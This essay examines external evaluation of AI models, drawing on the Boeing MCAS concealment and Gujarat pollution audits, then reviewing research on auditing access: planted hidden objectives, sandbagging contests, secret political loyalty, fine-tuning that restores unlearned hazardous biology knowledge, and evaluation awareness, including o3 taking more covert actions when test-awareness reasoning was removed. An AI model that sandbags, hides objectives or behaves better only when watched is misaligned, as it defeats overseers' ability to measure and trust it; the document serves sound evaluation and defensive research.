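The clearest account of deliberate withholding comes from aviation. Before US airlines could fly a new aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether it was airworthy and how much training pilots would need. Different groups made these two decisions. The Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decided on training, relied on a team of Boeing's technical pilots to tell it everything relevant. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), in which Boeing admitted the facts and the government agreed to postpone prosecution,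 describes what those pilots did.

Boeing wanted the group to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete on a tablet in a few hours. "Level D" training generally required a full-flight simulator. If Level B was enough, airlines that already flew older 737s would save a lot of money on training, and so have less reason to switch to a rival's aircraft. Boeing assessed the cost of simulator training at $243.6 million. In 2014, one of the technical pilots wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, he would be blamed for costing the company "tens of millions of dollars".

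The information concerned MCAS, flight-control software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. In 2015, Boeing told the evaluation group that MCAS could activate only during a sharp, high-speed turn that a passenger flight would not normally make. Boeing later expanded MCAS to work at nearly all speeds, including the low speeds typical of takeoff and landing. Boeing told the FAA staff judging airworthiness about the change, but did not tell the evaluation group. In August 2016, the group provisionally chose Level B, based partly on the old description.

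That November, the same technical pilot, who now led the team, noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." Neither man corrected the mistake, though they could have. When the group sent Boeing a draft of its report, the pilot proposed deleting a reference to MCAS, claiming that it operated outside normal flying conditions, which he now knew was untrue. He repeated the request in a January 2017 email that the Department of Justice later quoted in its criminal charge against Boeing. The group published its report in July 2017 without mentioning MCAS, and airlines' manuals and training materials also omitted it.

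The evaluation group learned about the expansion only after Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Even then, the second pilot told the group that he had not known about it. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, and the United States grounded the model three days later.

The 2021 agreement required Boeing to pay $2.51 billion in a $243.6 million penalty and compensation for airlines and victims' families. That was about ten times what it had expected to save on simulator training. Leaving aside the lives lost and Boeing's other costs from the grounding, concealment would have saved Boeing money on average if the chance of discovery was below about 10%. The pilots may not have calculated this. The pilot who led the team expected to be blamed if the group required more training, and a large penalty for the company years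 later would not have changed that.

In 2022, a jury found the team's former head not guilty of fraud. In 2024, the Justice Department said that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement, but in 2025 it made a new deal with the company, and a judge dismissed the charge. This account therefore relies on facts that Boeing admitted, not on a conviction.

Other Boeing employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change to MCAS, and the Justice Department cited this as one reason not to impose an independent monitor on the company. But the group that decided on pilot training didn't have the information. AI evaluation could go wrong in the same way, because developers often have several evaluators, each with different access. A developer might tell a government institute that it had changed a model late in training and not tell a private evaluator that had tested an earlier checkpoint.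 The private evaluator's report could then be accurate about that checkpoint and still mislead readers about the released model.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In New York and at Boeing, the people being tested withheld information, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, the auditors were a large part of the problem. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor to visit three times a year, measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different way of choosing and paying the auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

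Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. When independent engineers took their own readings, 59% were above the limit. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings.

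Over two years, the researchers studied 473 plants and moved about half, chosen at random, to a new system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

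Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so better firms joining does not fully explain the improvement. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The plants had reason to take accurate reports seriously, because the regulator had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten in the year before the study.

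The experiment changed auditors' incentives but not their access. Auditors under both systems could enter the plants and take the same measurements, so the results can't show whether plants would have let them see more or less under different rules. The experiment also introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the effect. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped further.

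According to the paper, plants under both systems knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their pollution controls on the day and switch them off afterwards. The new system's better incentives made auditors more honest about the plants they visited, but did not clearly persuade more plants to submit an audit. In the first year, 70% of plants in the new system submitted one, against 74% in the ordinary system. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some of the missing plants had closed or said they were exempt, and others chose to risk a penalty. New York's law similarly could not reach employers that declared themselves exempt.

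### How far the cases apply to AI

Companies in these cases withheld a great deal despite a legal duty, but we can't tell whether the duty made them withhold more, because most of the cases lack a voluntary system to compare with. Gujarat's experiment compared two compulsory systems, Boeing's training evaluation was compulsory throughout, and the first platform audits have no voluntary equivalent. New York comes closest to allowing a comparison, because public audits of hiring software were rare before the law. The law therefore probably increased what the public knows, even though some employers hid their results. Five of the first 19 audit reports that researchers found were published voluntarily by vendors, which the law doesn't cover. However, one employer said it had complied by no longer using the software for New York jobs, and an AI developer could similarly keep a model out of a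 jurisdiction with strict rules.

The cases may also make withholding look more common than it is. The evaluation group learned what Boeing's pilots had hidden because an aircraft crashed, and nobody has a comparable count of evaluations in which the manufacturer was candid. Still, Boeing's behaviour fits the earlier illustrative model, in which a company gains from a shallow test if passing it brings the same permission to sell as passing a thorough one.

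AI developers have a better excuse for withholding information than most of these companies did, because anyone who copies a frontier model's weights has the whole product and can run it on other computers. A rival gains little from a sample of a factory's wastewater, and an inspector can't steal an aircraft production line. Hiring software vendors also cited proprietary information, with much less at stake. When an AI developer cites it, an evaluator will often be unable to tell whether that is the real reason for withholding.

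Tests of AI are also less mature than tests of pollution. The engineers in Gujarat could expose a false reading because they used the same standard procedures as the auditors, at the same points in the plant and usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model can help make a pathogen, the reason may be that one of them wrote better prompts. Repeat checks could still reveal whether an evaluator ran the tests it reported, but they would be weaker evidence that its conclusion was right. The problem of announced visits could be worse for AI, because a model may recognise that it is being tested even without advance notice (evaluation awareness).

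Gujarat's experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, enough to assign them at random. But only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier AI model in depth, and even METR is small. Random assignment might therefore give a developer an evaluator without the right skills or available staff. A regulator would also find it hard to disqualify a poor evaluator if no other could take over the work.

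AI developers should be easier to regulate than New York City's employers in some ways. They usually build and hold their own models, so an evaluator doesn't have to persuade a separate vendor to cooperate. They are also few enough for a regulator to check every one, whereas the city has thousands of employers. Under the Illinois law, revenue determines which frontier developers need an audit, and outsiders can verify revenue more easily than how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. But the EU code of practice is closer to New York's law, because the code's exception for similarly safe models depends at first on the developer's own judgement.

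## How much does limited access change what an evaluation finds?

Researchers can measure the effect of access more directly with AI than with aircraft or factories, because they can plant a flaw in a model and see which auditors find it. In these experiments, auditors who could retrain a model found knowledge that prompting had missed. Tools for reading a model's internals gave mixed results, and well-designed prompting beat them in the largest comparison. Prompting is least reliable for showing that a rare or hidden behaviour is absent.

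### What repeated testing can rule out

Suppose a model fails dangerously once in every million queries, and an evaluator with black-box access sends it 100,000 randomly chosen queries. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5%, so the evaluator will probably see none.

Now suppose the evaluator doesn't know the failure rate and sees no failures. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of *n* clean tests is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. After 100,000 clean tests, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000. If the public sends the model 10 million queries a day, a rate just under that limit would produce almost 300 failures a day.

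| Number of tests | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure | Upper limit on the failure rate if every test is clean (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 3 in 1 million |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 in 1 million |

Running three million tests may be feasible for short questions that a computer can mark, but it is not feasible when a model works on each task for hours or a virologist has to read each answer.

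The table also applies only if the test queries resemble the ones users will send. Some failures depend on a trigger, such as a particular phrase or an unusual combination of circumstances. If no test query contains the trigger, the evaluator won't find the failure however many tests it runs, and the upper limit doesn't apply to queries that contain the trigger.

Evaluators also can't test every input. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. Evaluators have to guess which inputs matter, and Casper and colleagues warn that those guesses bias the results. Attackers need only one prompt that works, so a very low average failure rate offers little protection against them.

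### Altering the model instead of the prompt

Che and colleagues tested whether altering a model would let evaluators learn about prompts they hadn't thought of. They used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Researchers had trained these versions, using eight methods, to lose their knowledge of hazardous biology. The team tried to restore this knowledge with five kinds of prompt-based attack and six kinds of change to the models' activations or weights. They measured success with a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25%.

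The original model scored 70%. The best version from each of the eight removal methods scored between 24% and 32%, so the knowledge appeared to be mostly gone. The strongest prompt-based attacks raised those scores only to between 27% and 39%. Altering the model raised seven of the eight to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached 36%, but its output was often not fluent. One version scored 26% before any attack, 28% after the best prompt-based attack and 66% after the best alteration. An evaluator who could only send prompts would have wrongly reported that this version had lost the knowledge.

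Fine-tuning was especially effective, even when the team limited it to 16 training steps. On 64 of the 65 versions, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt-based attack. As a further check, co-authors at the UK's AI Security Institute supplied prompt-based attacks that the rest of the team couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65 versions.

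Fine-tuning therefore works as a cautious test. If it can't recover an ability, clever prompting probably can't either. The reverse doesn't follow. People who could only send prompts to the version that went from 26% to 66% might never have reached its knowledge, and the developer of a closed model could fairly object that fine-tuning overstates the danger from ordinary users. (It would not overstate the danger from someone who stole the weights.)

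The predictions were also less precise than "64 of 65" suggests. Forecasts of the worst prompt-based attack improved only moderately when they used results from altering the model as well as from prompting it. In one comparison, the correlation between forecast and outcome rose from 0.77 to 0.83. All 65 versions came from the same small model, and most were successive checkpoints from eight training runs, so they provide much less evidence than 65 unrelated models would.

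Fine-tuning access made the most difference in this experiment, and a developer can offer it through an API without giving deeper access to activations or gradients.

### Blind tests with human auditors

Altering a model is most useful when the evaluator already knows what to look for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, posed a more open-ended problem. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model.

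The result supports deeper access, but a single unsuccessful team is a very small sample. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder contest. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, in some tests. A second team had to identify those two, and the scoring in effect penalised false accusations. The second team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly accusing all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5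 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

The team had activations from the start, so the contest is not a simple comparison of black-box and white-box access. The probes did better than prompting and correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models across many tests. But they also wrongly flagged honest models with odd, harmless habits, and the team couldn't tell which flags were correct.

Training was much better at revealing what the models could do than at showing which ones had held back. After training on a single correct answer to a question of the same kind, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Some honest models improved too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

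For the pathogen question, that ambiguity matters little, because the evaluator wants to know what the model can do, not whether it was hiding anything. However, training on other kinds of task didn't work, so the evaluator would need at least one correct worked answer of the kind it was testing for, written by someone with the right expertise. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a model that underperforms because of its own goals might be harder to restore to full ability than models that researchers trained to underperform.

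### Having access and using it well

Contests between human teams are slow and can't be rerun with the same people, because they already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and trained the models not to admit to them. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

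With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best sets of tools were all black-box, with success rates of 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. In each, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts that took the target out of its usual role, for example by having it continue raw text. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with conversation alone. The access was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the method.

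The five white-box tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool, "honesty steering," alters a model's activations to push it towards truthful answers. With it, the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

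Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what the auditing agent learns from it the "tool-to-agent gap." Sometimes the agent ignored a useful tool. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it. At other times it found a clue but didn't understand it. For example, one model had a planted habit of cheating on coding problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features that people can label, showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

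A more capable agent might close some of this gap, since the experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have far surpassed. But the gap is a problem for any rule that only grants access, because an evaluator with white-box access and untested tools could learn less in 20 days than one with good prompting methods.

The black-box tools in *AuditBench* also required more than a normal chat interface. The agent had to be able to write the opening words of the model's reply, generate the user's side of the conversation, or run the model with no conversation format. A developer whose API permits only normal chat gives black-box access without the functions that worked best. An access rule that listed these functions by name could be more useful than one that required only "API access."

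An earlier comparison ranked the methods in a similar order. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to know something and deny knowing it. On two of the three kinds, an auditor who could write the start of the model's reply discovered the secret more than 90% of the time. Tools for reading activations also helped, but less. The researchers suggest this is because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations at that moment.

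All these rankings depend on how the researchers built the test models. Cywiński and colleagues had to change how they trained one kind of model because the training in an early draft of their study made white-box tools unrealistically effective on it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied this problem directly in *How to train your model organism*, auditing 163 models with planted biases in medical reasoning. Three white-box tools helped the auditor find a racial bias, but one of them made the auditor worse at finding an age bias. When they used a different method to retrain models from an older study, the success of one interpretability tool changed, especially where retraining had restored more of the model's general ability.

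Real products mostly have faults that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours that had arisen on their own. In one case, Google's Gemma model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two values were named "max" and "min." When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b," it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. They then asked a second AI model to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the behaviour. They gave it the conversation and, in some conditions, one of three tools for reading activations.

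None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied, and this held for predictors from all three companies. The tools surfaced relevant ideas but rarely the connection between them. One tool's output included an explicit statement that one thing caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that really mattered.

The test was narrow because the predictor could read activations but not alter them. An evaluator with black-box access could also have tried the new prompt instead of making a prediction. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that success on planted flaws will carry over to ordinary ones.

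### Models that recognise a test

More tests don't help if a model recognises them as tests and behaves better than usual. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is the main argument for white-box access to emerge since 2024. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all speculated in their written reasoning that they might be in a test.

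In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo examined whether thoughts about being tested affect behaviour by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and counting how often it then took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed passages about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Because they changed the reasoning themselves, the results are evidence that the belief influenced the behaviour and did not merely accompany it. An evaluator who relied on the 13.2% figure would have seen little more than half the rate measured without those thoughts.

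Editing a model's reasoning takes more than standard black-box access, but it doesn't require access to activations. Apollo's case for that access concerns models that recognise a test without writing that they do. When Anthropic studied its Mythos Preview model, it found awareness of being tested in the written reasoning 0.8% of the time and signs of unwritten awareness in the activations 6.5% of the time. With a newer technique that translates activations into sentences, it found signs of awareness 16% of the time where the model had written nothing about a test.

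Nobody knows the true rate, so it's hard to judge how accurate these figures are. The technique behind the 16% figure is one of the three that didn't help in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment. A model's activations may also contain the idea of a test without affecting what the model does.

An evaluator can make better use of the activations by suppressing the internal signal and checking whether the model behaves worse without it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. The test needs a control, such as suppressing an unrelated signal by the same amount, because *AuditBench* showed that interfering with activations can itself produce faults that the model doesn't normally have.

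Apollo wants external evaluators to have access to the model's raw reasoning and activations, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and any method the developer has for suppressing evaluation awareness. Apollo carries out such evaluations and so has an interest in getting more access, but the o3 experiment supports its central point. However, Apollo goes too far in advising evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness materially affects every black-box result. It casts doubt on the result when a model fails a dangerous task or behaves well, but a model that completes the task has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test.

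### What documents and time would catch

Even full access to the model leaves some errors that only outside-the-box information would reveal. If the questions in a biology test were in the training data, a model may score well from memory, and the evaluator will overestimate its ability. An evaluator who can search the training data can check for this. Evaluators may also underestimate a model's ability if they don't know that a standing instruction tells it to avoid a subject or that a filter blocks its answers. Casper and colleagues note that evaluators with black-box access can't examine the filter and the model separately.

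Training data can also reveal problems that the evaluator had no reason to test for. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) studied a model with a planted bias towards one politician. A set of prompting techniques never detected the bias until the auditors knew whom it favoured, but an automated check of the training data flagged the examples responsible. Less detailed information can still help the evaluator decide what to test. If the developer discloses how much hazardous material got past its filters, and on which topics, the evaluator can test those topics most thoroughly.

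Internal test results help with a different kind of error. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may report only tests it ran with the safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around them. Full reports would reveal this. OpenAI once assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings, but an evaluator can't learn from such a statement about a danger that only the developer tested for.

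Extra time mainly helps evaluators catch their own mistakes. Suppose a model would complete 60% of 50 tasks, but a faulty tool makes ten of them impossible. It will then score about 48%. An evaluator with time to read the failed attempts can repair the tool and rerun those tasks, while one with only a few days may have to publish the lower figure. Evaluators can also use the time to correct errors in the other direction, such as an alarming result that doesn't recur. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators with three weeks or less will often find only obvious vulnerabilities.

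Most of these points rest on reasoning and individual cases. Researchers have often compared prompting with white-box tools, but they have rarely measured the effect of giving similar evaluators different documents or amounts of time. There is therefore less evidence on outside-the-box information, though the experiments with training data suggest it can matter as much as access to the model.

### Where black-box testing is enough

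Under the right conditions, an auditor can learn nearly everything it needs through queries alone. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small models to predict death or disability after a stroke and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as underestimating the risk for one group of patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every copy three times, seeing only the predictions, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A typical run took 16 minutes. When Liu and Yang also supplied the weights for two models, GPT-6 Astra's descriptions of how those models worked were barely more accurate.

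These stroke models were close to ideal for black-box testing because they had only 25 inputs, returned an exact number instead of prose, and could not recognise a test. Their flaws were also common. Those that concerned a group of patients affected between 6% and 13% of all patients, so a random sample of 1,000 would include at least about 60 affected patients. A sample of 1,000 chatbot responses would probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million.

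Even here, black-box testing produced many false alarms. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the problems that GPT-6 Astra reported, and 60% of them did not hold up. Most of those were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 reports described something that wasn't in the model at all. An evaluator with only query access can still weed out these false alarms by testing each suspicion with new queries, if it has enough time and a large enough query allowance.

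Black-box testing is adequate for similar questions about a frontier model. It can measure how often a common failure occurs in typical use, or whether a model treats two groups of users differently. Goyal and colleagues also found that deeper access mattered relatively little for this comparison between groups. Black-box testing can also prove that an ability exists, since one verified success is enough. It works well when a model's written reasoning reveals a problem. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, black-box auditors did better on models whose reasoning mentioned the planted bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79.

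Prompting alone is a poor way to establish that a model lacks some knowledge or behavior. An evaluator who has only sent prompts can't say with much confidence that the model has no hidden trigger, has lost knowledge its developer tried to remove, or would behave as well if it didn't suspect a test. The evaluator also can't confirm the developer's account of how it trained and tested the model.

If a developer offers the evaluator with the pathogen question only an API key, the evaluator should ask first for the helpful-only version, permission to fine-tune it, and the transcripts of the developer's own biology tests. It should ask next for activations, mainly to check whether the model had recognised the test. The evaluator would be wise to try its tools beforehand on open models with known flaws, to get some idea of how often the tools raise false alarms.

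## How can evaluators get deep access without leaking the model or its secrets?

An evaluator can study a model's activations without holding a copy of the model, as developers' own researchers already do with their largest models. Security, which developers often give as their reason for refusing deep access, is therefore only a partly valid objection. Hiding the evaluator's tests from the developer at the same time is harder. Special hardware can protect both the model and the tests, but its first public use on a proprietary model came only in August 2026, with one of Google's smaller models. Cryptographic proofs can now establish which model generated a short reply, but this takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much computation as generating the reply.

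### What could leak

Even black-box access carries a risk of theft. An evaluator's software connects to the model using a key, which works like a password, and anyone who steals the key to a helpful-only version can ask it for help with an attack. The model's replies are also worth stealing because a rival could train an imitation on them, especially if they include raw reasoning.

Token probabilities can reveal part of a model's architecture. Before a language model picks a token, it computes a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the "hidden dimension," a measure of the network's width. It multiplies this list by a fixed matrix to get a score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens, then converts those scores into probabilities. Each set of scores therefore depends on only *d* numbers. If an outsider collects the scores for 5,000 prompts and finds that only 4,096 of the sets are independent, with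 the rest being combinations of those, then *d* is 4,096.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite a 2024 attack of this kind. They think a contract could address the risk and that software might one day detect the systematic queries the attack requires.

White-box access exposes more, because rivals might be able to reconstruct parts of a model from its activations, and an evaluator who could run any program next to the weights could try to copy them out. Outside-the-box information includes training methods, which can save a competitor a great deal of computing power. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* lists stolen weights as a possible result of an attack on AI systems and describes a joint research programme on protecting them.

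Evaluators are attractive targets for attackers. In February 2026, METR (2026) described its precautions, which include giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda," and letting only the researchers on an evaluation see that model's output. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that had happened since then.

The first began in March, when a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw silently switched off the login page, and an attacker asked one of the agents for its key. The attacker used about $600,000 in credits on public models over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use so much computing and partly because it wasn't paying for the credits.

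In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to phish its staff. At the time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer could have exposed unpublished data, including some sensitive model outputs that METR had put in the database by mistake. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR believes the attackers never found it. METR has since hired a security lead.

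In both incidents, the exposed material was on computers that the developers did not control, and neither incident involved a model's weights. This is a good reason to keep sensitive material on the developer's machines, but a much weaker reason to stop evaluators from examining activations on those machines.

### The evaluator has secrets too

Bucknall and colleagues argue that most proposals for secure access protect only the developer. In their definition, Pₘ is the part of the model owner's knowledge that the owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and Rₑ is the part that the evaluator needs. If these overlap (Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅), there is a privacy problem. The evaluator also has private information, Pₑ, and the owner may need some of what the evaluator knows, Rₘ. If Pₑ and Rₘ also overlap, the privacy problem is mutual.

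Suppose the evaluator with the pathogen question has written 300 unpublished questions on laboratory procedure. It wants to know how often the model's activations contain the right answer when the model writes a wrong one. The activations belong to both Pₘ and Rₑ, because the developer guards them and the evaluator needs them. The questions belong to Pₑ. The developer doesn't need to read them for their own sake, but it wants to be sure the evaluator isn't trying to extract the model, and the obvious way to check is to watch every query.

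Test questions that the developer has seen may end up in the training data for its next model, even by accident, and a high score would then be weak evidence of that model's ability. For this reason, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark kept their fully private questions away from OpenAI's o3 and tested it on a "semi-private" set, which they accepted might leak. Questions about pathogens or cyberattacks can also be dangerous in themselves.

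A developer that knows the test conditions could also cheat. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and runs the model itself.

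Some developers offer "zero data retention," a promise not to keep customers' queries. Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that safety auditors who rely on this promise have no evidence that the software enforces it. In November 2026, the security firm Dragos reported privacy failures at several companies that run AI models for customers, and some of the affected queries had been marked for zero retention. The report is evidence that such promises can fail, but it doesn't show that any developer has kept an evaluator's queries.

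Evaluators can also miss things when they keep their methods secret from the developer. After an early audit by METR's predecessor, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known how they were testing. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give evaluators more information about the model. Their reply is more convincing for a fixed set of questions, which becomes worthless if it leaks, than for open-ended investigation. An evaluator exploring activations without a fixed test has less to hide and would benefit more from talking to the people who built the model.

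### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | What the developer can see of the tests | What the evaluator could leak | Scale so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interface | Developer's servers | Everything, unless it chooses not to look | Whatever the results contain | Frontier models, mostly by developers' own staff |
| Secure room or company laptop | Developer's servers | Everything done on its machines | What people remember | Frontier models |
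| Secure enclave | Protected hardware that either side or a cloud company can host | The program, but not the questions | The agreed results, and perhaps details of the architecture | A small commercial model |
| Cryptographic proof of a reply | Developer's servers | Prompts and replies | The replies, but nothing about the weights from the proof | An open model with 400 billion parameters, short replies only |

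With a restricted interface, the evaluator sends its 300 questions and a program to the developer's server. The program runs the model, records its activations, trains a probe on some practice questions, and applies the probe to the real ones. The server then sends back the result. This is "de facto white-box" access because the evaluator can analyze the model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's server.

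The developer can limit how much data the evaluator gets back. Yes-or-no results for 300 questions take up less than 40 bytes, while the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters fill about 200 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, so no program could smuggle the model out in the results. But a limit that tight would also stop the evaluator from browsing the activations for things it hadn't thought to test. If the developer instead allowed one gigabyte a day, a thief would still need 200 days to copy the weights, which would give the developer plenty of time to notice.

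This arrangement leaves the evaluator unprotected. The developer can record the questions, and in one well-known design it must read and approve the evaluator's program before running it. The evaluator must also trust that the server loaded the right model and ran the program unchanged.

A secure room, or a laptop that the developer issues and controls, is better for exploratory work because the evaluator can see each result before choosing what to try next. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible." By late 2026, METR staff were using company hardware at Anthropic. The kind of attacker who targeted METR can't reach keys and transcripts that stay on the developer's machines. But the developer can log everything the evaluator does, and evaluators still leave with what they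 have learned.

### The same test inside an enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden from everyone outside it, including the computer's owner, while computing on that data. The hardware also signs a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which code is running. In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe. Their procedure, applied to the 300 questions, would work like this:

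1. The developer supplies a mock model and the evaluator supplies mock questions. These have the right format but no confidential content.
2. The evaluator writes its program using the mock versions, and specifies what the program will output and who will receive it.
3. Both sides read the program and sign it, without seeing the real model or the real questions.
4. The enclave starts. Each side checks the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running the code they signed.
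5. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
6. The program measures the activations and sends the agreed result to the evaluator. The enclave then shuts down and erases what is left.

The evaluator learns, for example, that the activations contained the right answer for 120 of the 300 questions, but never sees the activations. The developer learns how the test works without learning the questions.

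The 2024 pilot was tiny, using GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for confidential material. It took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, but moving the data and running the computation took only 71 seconds. Enclaves slow a GPU by less than 5%, so human approval was the main bottleneck. At 28 minutes per revision, an evaluator who wanted to revise its program 50 times would need about 23 hours, mostly for approvals.

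The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which was harmless for GPT-2. With a confidential model, the evaluator would probably learn something about the architecture from the activation test, because the evaluator has to tell the program which layer to read. Trask and colleagues were working on ways to avoid this.

The first test with real secrets came two years later. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that outside evaluators had tested a Gemini Flash-Lite model against confidential benchmarks. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran unreleased prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in GPU enclaves on Google's cloud. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. NIST,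 the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on such evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

The pilot showed that a large developer's lawyers and security staff can agree to the arrangement, which no laboratory demonstration could have shown. But it tested only prompts and responses. Measuring activations in an enclave should also be possible, since the program only has to record more of the computation, but neither pilot's write-up describes this.

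Flash-Lite is also much smaller than a flagship model, which developers spread over many chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that auditors might not learn enough about such a system from the results of an enclave on a single chip. Trask and colleagues add that the timing of messages between chips could leak details of how the model works. Enclaves are therefore ready for benchmarks on small commercial models but unproven for white-box work on the largest ones.

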